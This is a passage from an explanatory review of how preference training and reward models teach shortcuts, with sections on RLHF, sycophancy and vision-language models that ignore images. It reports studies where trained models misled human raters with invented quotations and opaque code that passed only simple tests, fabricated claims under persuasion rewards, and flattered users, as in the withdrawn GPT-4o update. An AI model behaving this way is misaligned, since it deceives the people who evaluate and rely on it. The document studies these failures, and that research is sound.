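The same method reduced a bias against uncertainty. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Afterwards, they still scored the direct answer higher on questions they had judged correctly, but scored the hedged one higher on questions they had judged incorrectly.

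Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model picked the right answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to pick the user's answer when it was right, or had other drawbacks.

Some biases are hard to remove with this method because removing them also weakens the reward for correctness. Suppose the reward depends on correctness along a direction at an angle θ to the one that the developers remove. The effect of correctness on the reward then falls to sin²θ of its original size. At 90 degrees nothing is lost, but at 30 degrees only a quarter remains. The angle seems to be close to 90 degrees for length. It is closer to 30 degrees for agreement with the user, since users are often right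 and a good answer will then agree with them.

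## Whether training exploits what human raters miss

Some biases in reward models, such as favouring answers that agree with the user, may come from the people whose judgements the models imitate. If raters reliably catch some mistakes and miss others, training on their approval could teach a model to avoid only the mistakes they catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by training models on two difficult tasks and paying people to judge the outputs before and after. (Wen, Liu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about answer checking and valid reasoning, are a different group.)

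### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developers really want, which in this study is a correct answer. The human reward is the judgement of a person with limited time. The training reward is what the policy trains on, such as a reward model's score. If training raises the human reward but not the oracle reward, the policy has learned something that gets higher scores from people as well as from the reward model.

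The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages roughly 5,000 tokens long. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A model based on Llama 2 7B chose an option and wrote an argument for it. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

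In the second task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators' methods. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

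In the main study, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an output. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed applicants who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

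| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to the figures Xu reproduces. The last column covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model chose the same wrong option both times and only its argument changed. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance, although the study counted "unsure" as disapproval.

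Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

### What the persuasive errors looked like

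Both the original and the trained model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained model's was more relevant. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. Both models wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The original model offered only loose reasoning, while the trained one added invented quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed with the trained model, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

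The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it contradicted itself less. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed at once. Consistent arguments are normally better, so it's reasonable for raters to reward consistency, but it is weak evidence of which option is right.

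The trained model's incorrect programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator recognized only the original model's program as incorrect. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

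Wen and colleagues ran a control that used the oracle reward itself for training. Correctness rose, and evaluators approved wrong outputs much less often than after the main training. This reward also depended only on the final output, so the control supports the data view. But on the reading questions, the arguments remained unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

### A judge without the passage

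Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in ICLR Blogposts that they meant to build on this study but found two problems in its code. The human evaluators had the passage, but the reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish an accurate quotation from an invented one, so it can only reward arguments that sound right.

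The policy didn't have the whole passage either, because the code cut each story after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o labelled the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. A policy that guessed on the training questions with insufficient text and answered the rest correctly would score about 56% (0.114 + 0.886/2). The original policy started at about 52%, so it had little room to become more accurate under any reward, unless the wording of the options gave the answer away.

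In a rerun of the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. The trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, on about 98% of questions. Giving the same letter doesn't lower the reward when the policy can't work out the answer and the judge can't check it, and training could then improve only the argument.

Chandna and colleagues then made three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take much longer inputs. They rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model's prompt showed which quotations matched the story exactly. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

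Part of this gain may have come from learning the required format. Their training curves start at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and early in training some responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. But learning the format can't explain the rise from 50% to 72%.

To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full stories. But reward hacking, which they defined as a rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. This control doesn't support that, because the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop the fall in accuracy. Their definition also excludes a policy whose arguments become more persuasive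 while its accuracy stays at 50%, although that is close to what the human study found.

The re-run was also limited to the general reward model. Chandna and colleagues recruited no human evaluators, so they don't know whether people would have approved fewer wrong answers from their policy. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which was too much computing for them to test the model and the prompts separately.

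They didn't repeat the programming experiment, but they found that its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

### The original authors' reply

*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, a longer version of the article on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, to simulate raters who don't have time to check a long text. They call the study a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case for studying a problem. They still regard the deception as unintended, because they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving people. They add that cutting long inputs is common in training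 software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

The reply is partly persuasive, because raters often judge answers without the relevant documents, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will lack the same information. The reply also cites earlier experiments whose judges could not read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second debater who argued for the other option.

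The reply is harder to reconcile with the original paper, which presented the results as arising from "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted them with studies that used rewards designed to be hacked. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the LessWrong version. An appendix to the paper does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, which did include part of it, so readers could hardly have noticed the difference. As of late October 2026, the original authors had not replied further in the LessWrong discussion.

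On the reading questions, the study mostly shows what happens when the judge lacks the evidence and the policy lacks most of it. In that case, the reward favours plausible arguments, which mislead people too. Supplying the evidence, along with a better model and better prompts, reversed the result for accuracy, as the data view predicts.

### Raters who have the evidence but not the time

The exchange leaves open what training does when raters have the evidence but lack the time or skill to use it. The evaluators in the human study were in this position. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, and a person reading 240 words a minute gets through about a fifth of it in three minutes. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, the evaluators approved more than 40% of its wrong answers. If a developer trained a reward model on such verdicts, it would still be learning from mistaken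 labels even if it were given the full passage.

The programming experiment is the better evidence here. The evaluators had the full problem description and could run any test, but they wrote only a few simple ones, and the training reward used similarly simple tests. The policy learned to pass simple tests, including ones that were not used in training. This supports the outcome view's claim that people can have everything they need and still reward the wrong thing. The control with the oracle reward shows that a thorough set of tests largely removes the problem, so the weakness was in the checking rather than in the use of outcomes. However, many tasks have no thorough set of tests.

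More recently, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for changing a receiver's belief, whatever methods they used. On a test set named after London's Old Bailey criminal court, a model trained with a stubborn receiver went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The model used false information at a rate of nearly 1.0 after training with the stubborn receiver and 0.73 after training with a neutral one. These figures show what happens when nothing in the reward opposes fabrication, whereas ordinary raters are asked to judge quality and can penalize a falsehood they notice.

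### Confident wording and agreement with the user

Giving raters more time might not change some of their preferences, such as their liking for confident answers. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that people tend to overlook errors in assertively worded responses.

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. They also found that optimizing against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

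Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference among raters becomes a change in the policy. They consider a prompt containing a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Their result can be written in the same form as the earlier odds formula:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers).

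The averages are over the answers the model gives before training. In the earlier formula, all answers of one kind earn the same reward. Here rewards can vary within each kind, so a few very high scores can determine the outcome.

Suppose every correcting answer scores 0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score −0.1, and 10% are charming enough to score 0.3. Agreeing answers then score 0.06 less on average. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 0.95, so sycophancy falls slightly. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 2.3, because the policy can move further towards the few charming answers. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect sycophancy to fall in both cases.

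Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward for agreement back to the raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the mean of these log-odds is positive. The mean can be negative even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the mean is about −0.09 and the reward model favours correction on average.

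Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's wrong suggestion. They added such a suggestion to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

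Training on preferences doesn't always make models more sycophantic. On most of these prompts, truthful answers earned the higher reward, and stronger optimization helped. The percentages depend on how the answers were generated, since a model told to agree may write differently from one that agrees unprompted. In the one comparison that included an RLHF-trained model, that model was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

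How to reduce sycophancy may depend on why raters favour agreement. They may find an agreeable answer kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. If they are right, developers could reduce sycophancy by having someone else judge the answers, but they did not test this.

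They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of agreeing answers. In the example with β = 0.1, that amount would be about 0.085. Developers would need a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as well.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

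On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had said the model seemed slightly "off", as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, but users in trials had responded well, and the company went ahead.

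This is a company's account of its own product, not a controlled experiment, and the update included other changes. It does fit Shapira and colleagues' analysis, since the people pressing the buttons had also written the prompts. Both the old and new rewards depended only on outputs, but OpenAI says the old one had restrained the behaviour the new one encouraged. Chandna and colleagues accept this kind of case as evidence that optimizing for approval can produce misleading models. They distinguish it from training on the judgements of paid annotators, who have no personal stake in the answer.

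### Random errors and shared ones

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated near-identical material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 19.9% of such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's offer to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7% of pairs differed by at least that much, though those prompts were only similar in meaning. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

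A model needn't learn anything from inconsistency of this kind. Suppose raters choose the grounded answer over the shortcut in 55% of comparisons. With 100 labels, there is about a 16% chance that the majority favours the shortcut. With 10,000 labels, the chance is close to zero. Now suppose the raters share a mild bias and choose the grounded answer only 45% of the time. With 100 labels, the majority still has about a 16% chance of favouring the grounded answer, but with 10,000 it is almost certain to favour the shortcut. More data therefore averages out noise but makes the reward model more certain to learn a shared bias. Training can then amplify that bias, as in the earlier odds derivation.

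Noise averages out in this way only if it is spread evenly. In the earlier example with two features, a rater who guessed only on conflicting pairs still taught the reward model to rely on the shortcut. Rushed raters probably make errors in the same pattern, because they don't have time to check the passage for the pairs that require it.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency they found isn't evenly spread. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. The scale may explain part of this link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it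 doesn't show which group was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would produce better reward models.

Asking people to rate the same item twice reveals noise in their ratings but not a consistent bias. A rater who always prefers the answer that agrees with the user would pass every consistency test. To detect this bias, developers need questions whose answers they already know, and wrong answers that are as well written as the right ones.

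## Whether preference training makes vision-language models ignore the image

Few studies have measured how much a vision-language model relies on the image both before and after preference training, but many have removed the images at some stage.

### How researchers measure hallucination

A vision-language model hallucinates when it states something the image does not support, such as that there is a knife beside the fruit bowl when there isn't one. This can happen because the model ignores the image or misreads it. A model can also ignore the image without hallucinating, for example by correctly guessing that the bananas are yellow.

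CHAIR, a measure that Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects in a model's description with a list of the objects in the image. The object-level score is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. If a model mentions a bowl, bananas, an apple and a knife, and there is no knife, the score is 25%. The response-level score is the share of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image. A model can lower both scores by saying less, so some benchmarks also report coverage, the share of the image's objects that the description mentions.

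MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues' work on giving captions to reward models, instead uses 96 open-ended questions, 12 in each of eight categories. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6 and marks whether it contains a hallucination. With so few questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

### Questions that give away their answers

In the mid-2010s, researchers found that models could answer many questions about images from the wording alone. People mostly ask about things they can see, so "yes" is a good guess when a question begins "Is there a clock". Researchers call such expectations language priors.

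Newer data has the same problem. For *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues collected questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 77.3 percentage points in one domain and by only 1.2 in another.

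They also work out how much a model loses by ignoring the image in ordinary supervised training, where it learns to predict the correct answer. With A the answer, Q the question and V the image, the best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model overall by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the photograph always settles the colour of the bananas, and 90% of them are yellow and the rest green. Ignoring the photographs then costs 0.33 per answer. If 99% are yellow, it costs only 0.06. Supervised training on such questions gives a model little reason to use the image, and that training usually comes before any preference training.

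### DPO with the images removed

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether DPO teaches a model to use images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, and then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

They blamed the DPO objective for letting the model ignore the image. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, show how by splitting the model's preference for answer A over answer B into two parts. With q the question and m the image,

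log π(A|q,m) − log π(B|q,m) = [log π(A|q) − log π(B|q)] + contribution of the image.

DPO rewards a larger total, so if the wording of the answers is enough to raise the first part on every pair, the loss can fall while the second part stays at zero.

The data are another possible explanation. The 10,000 pairs came from VLFeedback, on which reward models without images were almost as accurate as those with them. Wang and colleagues point out that larger samples of this data didn't improve DPO's results, but if the data are the problem, more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help either.

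The paper that introduced mDPO also trained a second model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, and compared mDPO with plain DPO. In the table, the CHAIR and coverage scores come from two different benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench | Descriptions with a false object (CHAIR) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | Before preference training | 0.58 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B | DPO | 0.56 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
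| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 0.42 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA 7B | Before preference training | 0.57 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA 7B | DPO | 0.65 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA 7B | mDPO | 0.54 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Plain DPO raised LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 0.57 to 0.65, but this is a difference of about seven questions out of 96 and could easily be chance. The share of LLaVA's descriptions that mentioned a false object fell. The results show that DPO did little to reduce hallucination in these two models, but they are weak evidence that it made hallucination worse.

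### A loss that holds the answer fixed

mDPO adds pairs in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image differs. One image is the original, m, and the other is a random crop of less than 20% of it, m′. With y the preferred answer, π the policy and π₀ the reference, the added loss is

−log σ( β · log(π(y|m,q)/π₀(y|m,q)) − β · log(π(y|m′,q)/π₀(y|m′,q)) ).

If the policy makes y more likely regardless of the image, both terms rise equally and the increase cancels. Suppose the reference model gives y four times as much probability with the full image as with the crop. With β = 0.1, a policy that ignored the image would have a loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.69 at the start of training. The loss falls below its starting value only if replacing the crop with the full image raises the probability of y by a larger factor under the policy than under the reference model.

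A second added loss, −log σ(β · log(π(y|m,q)/π₀(y|m,q))), discourages the preferred answer from losing probability, as it often does under DPO. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with and without each added loss. Its hallucination rate was 0.42 with both, 0.48 with only the image loss, 0.53 with only the second loss and 0.56 with neither. Replacing the crops with unrelated images gave a rate of 0.46, probably because a model can reject an unrelated image without examining the details.

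Bunny improved but also mentioned fewer objects, with its coverage falling from 74.1% with DPO to 67.4% with mDPO. Some of the reduction in false objects may therefore come from shorter or more cautious descriptions. LLaVA lost less coverage and still mentioned slightly more objects than before preference training.

Bunny's average MMHal-Bench score was higher after mDPO than after DPO, and about half of the gain came from the 12 questions with a false premise, such as a question about an object that isn't there. On these, it scored 1.50 out of 6 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. On the 12 questions about attributes such as colour, it scored 3.92 before preference training, 3.25 after DPO and 3.08 after mDPO. Twelve questions are too few to prove a decline, but mDPO's benefit clearly varied with the kind of question.

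The added pairs still train the model on whole answers, without feedback on its reasoning. The improvement from mDPO is therefore evidence for the data view, which holds that one cause of shortcuts is an objective that lets the model ignore its input.

### What later tests of DPO found

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested both methods on more than 5,000 of the human-corrected pairs in RLHF-V. The table gives hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench.

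| Model | Before preference training | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 37.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1% | 11.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.3% | 18.8% | 21.3% |

Plain DPO reduced hallucination in all three models and did better than mDPO. That ranking is uncertain because the study was designed to test a third method, and mDPO ran with settings from the original mDPO paper. But the results show that DPO does not always make vision-language models hallucinate more.

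A lower hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model has learned to use the image. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, DPO lowered the accuracy of all three models, by 1.4 percentage points for LLaVA and by 0.2 or less for the others. The models may have learned to leave out details they might get wrong in open-ended answers without becoming better at recognizing objects. On HallusionBench, a test of visual and factual errors, DPO improved LLaVA from 47.7% to 55.6%, while the other two models hardly changed.

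*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) applied one round of DPO to a two-billion-parameter model, using pairs of the model's own answers. Hallucination fell slightly under every method of choosing the preferred answer, including choosing at random. Random labels contain no information about the image, so some other effect of the training must have caused the reduction.

Two studies compare more directly how a model uses images before and after DPO. In one, Feng and colleagues removed the most important part of each of 200 images and compared LLaVA's internal representations of the intact and damaged versions. The representations largely overlapped both before and after DPO. This suggests that the model was already insensitive to such details and that DPO didn't correct this, though overlapping representations don't show how its answers would change. Their remedy resembles mDPO's,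 but it masks each image at random several times and uses the version least similar to the original.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image and a text that contradicted each other. Before DPO, the model strongly favoured whichever came second. After DPO on 1,834 preference pairs, it followed misleading images less often overall. It favoured the text more when the text came second, and the image slightly less when the image came second. DPO can therefore change how much a model relies on an image. But these pairs came from a dataset built around misleading passages, so the result doesn't show what effect ordinary preference pairs would have.

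### Rewarding correct answers with every training image blank

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, ran a similar control for RLVR. They collected about 8,000 physics problems that GPT-5-mini judged to require the image, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B to give correct final answers. One run used the original diagrams, and the other, called blind training, replaced every diagram with a black rectangle.

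For testing, they prepared 1,000 other problems, each in four versions, all with intact images. The first version describes everything in words. The second moves the structure, such as the connections in a circuit, into a diagram. The third moves the labels and values into the diagram too. The fourth presents the whole problem, including the question, as a single image.

Accuracy on the text-only version rose from 9.9% to 18.3% after normal training and to 20.9% after blind training. On the single-image version, it rose from 6.4% to 10.8% after normal training and to 13.0% after blind training. The gap between the two versions grew from 3.5 percentage points to 7.5 and 7.9 respectively, partly because all the scores rose. The ratio of single-image to text-only accuracy fell only from 65% to 59% after normal training and to 62% after blind training.

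On mathematics benchmarks, blind training often produced much of the gain from normal training, and sometimes all of it. But on two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, the model trained with images clearly did better.

Xiang and colleagues then deleted text from the training problems to find out what the blind models had learned from. Blind training still raised accuracy on MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark, by as much as 26.6 percentage points when they deleted 25% of the text, but by almost nothing when they deleted all of it. They also deleted one kind of text at a time and found that the answer options were an important clue in mathematics, but no single kind of text explained the gains in physics.

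They also ruled out two simpler explanations. The gain did not change steadily as they blanked between 10% and 90% of the training images, as it should have if it came from some peculiarity of all-black images. The model had also learned more than the required answer format. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was following the format at least 90% of the time, blind training added another 19.1 points on one mathematics test and 3.9 on MathVerse, while normal training added 21.2 and 9.6.

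In their explanation, Xiang and colleagues distinguish a single problem from a dataset. A problem may be impossible to solve without its diagram, but a large collection of such problems still contains regularities in the wording, answer options, formulas and typical answers. A model can learn these from guesses that happen to be right. Checking that each problem needs its image therefore doesn't guarantee that training on the whole set will require the model to use the images.

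It is less clear that the blind models learned a shortcut. Xiang and colleagues use that word, but they also attribute most of the physics gain to better general problem solving, such as choosing the right law and rearranging equations. That skill would still help if the diagram changed, so it isn't a shortcut under the definition used here. Deleting the text prevents models from learning either shortcuts or general problem solving, so the control cannot distinguish between the two.

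### Whether blind training teaches guessing

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, ran tests that help separate the two. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,100 geometry problems with either the normal images or blank ones, then tested every model with and without images. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

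| Model | Training | Tested with images | Tested with blank images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 39.72% | 23.82% | 15.90 |
| 3B | Normal | 44.74% | 26.12% | 18.62 |
| 3B | Blank images | 42.25% | 25.45% | 16.80 |
| 7B | None | 50.89% | 29.20% | 21.69 |
| 7B | Normal | 53.52% | 30.68% | 22.84 |
| 7B | Blank images | 53.15% | 31.54% | 21.61 |

Training without real images produced half of the normal gain in the smaller model and 86% in the larger one. *Same Reward, Different Skills*, by Ye and colleagues, reports similar proportions. It also reports that long training with real images can weaken a model's grounding in the image without lowering its benchmark scores.

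When the test images were blank too, the smaller blind-trained model did slightly worse than the normally trained one, and the larger did slightly better. If blind training mainly taught models to guess, both should have had a clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that blind training improves general reasoning. They also trained the larger model on images taken from other problems, and it scored 54.23%, higher than after normal training. With only 2,100 problems and small differences, that ranking could easily change in another run.

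In the same table, blanking the test images lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 15.90 points before normal training and 18.62 points afterwards. For the larger model, the drop grew from 21.69 to 22.84 points. The proportional drop was almost unchanged, with both models keeping between 57% and 60% of their accuracy without images at either stage. Normal training therefore added little to the models' use of images and didn't reduce it. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that current reinforcement learning leads models to rely more on textual priors.

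### Whether longer reasoning weakens perception

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

The reasoning models also gave less attention weight to the image. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step, but they are only a rough guide to what information the model uses. Attention to the image may fall just because a longer response adds more text to attend to. So Liu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning directly, by shifting the model's internal state towards long or short responses. Accuracy usually rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer, and the best length was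 shorter for perception than for mathematics.

The decline was not specific to rewards for correct answers. On a new benchmark, the four larger models trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 62.0% on perception questions, while the two trained to imitate written solutions before reinforcement learning averaged 57.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches rigid patterns of reasoning. However, the models also differed in their training data, and the study did not retrain any of them under controlled conditions.

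The two studies used the same family of models but disagree about how reinforcement learning affects the models' use of images, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted errors on questions about ordinary scenes, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy on mathematics problems depended on having the image. A model could become worse at counting people and still need the diagram to find an angle, or it could use images as much as before but misread them more often. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to also blank the images in the perception tests, using the same models before and after a single training run.

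### Answers about images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 200 questions about images without attaching any images. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers added a common instruction to base the answer on the visual evidence, most models described details of the missing images for 90% to 100% of the questions.

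Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a mirage. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah and Haque (2026) report mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 vision-language models.

Four leading models also kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy across six benchmarks when they weren't given the images. Some of this is luck, because one of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that scored 80% on it with images would keep more than 60% of that accuracy by guessing at random. Luck can't explain how well a text-only model did in the same study. The model had three billion parameters and was trained on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

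When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Benchmark designers often use this kind of request to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss many such questions.

As a remedy, the study proposes removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The filter is too strict, however, because it also removes questions that models guess correctly. If questions have five options and three models guess independently, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions.

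Asadi and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results show a shortcut in the models and the benchmarks but not that preference training caused it. They hypothesize that models learn to ignore images during joint training on images and text, when prior knowledge is often enough to predict the answer. Some newer versions of a model produced mirages more often than older ones, but successive versions differ in much more than their preference training.

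Ahmed and colleagues also attribute the problem to ordinary supervised training. The training data rarely include a missing or mismatched image, so the loss never trains a model to handle one. To test this, they trained ten models to decline when the image was blank or mismatched and to answer when it was the right one. Before this training, the models answered as if they had valid evidence on 45.0% to 88.2% of blank or mismatched images, and afterwards on 2.9% to 18.1%. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The training also made models refuse valid questions. One model refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of them across four runs.

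This shows that suitable examples can largely remove the behaviour, but the models had already been through their developers' full training, so we can't tell which stage produced it. To test preference training, researchers would take a model from just before that stage and train one copy on the preference pairs and another, by ordinary supervised learning, on the preferred answers alone. They would then give the original model and both copies the same questions with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and no image.

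If the original model already produced mirages as often as the copies, preference training would not be the source of them. If both copies became less sensitive to the image, the cause would probably be the answers they trained on. If only the copy trained on preferences became less sensitive, that would suggest the comparisons were the cause.

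## Whether checking the final answer makes the reasoning count

Checking answers to text problems against a correct answer key removes the rater's errors but leaves the reasoning unchecked. Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers tend to assume that the answer came from that reasoning.

This assumption can fail because the reasoning is wrong or because the model would have given the same answer without it. Either fault can occur without the other, since a model can write a correct derivation for an answer it had already settled on or get its answer by following a faulty derivation.

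### Measuring whether a model uses its reasoning

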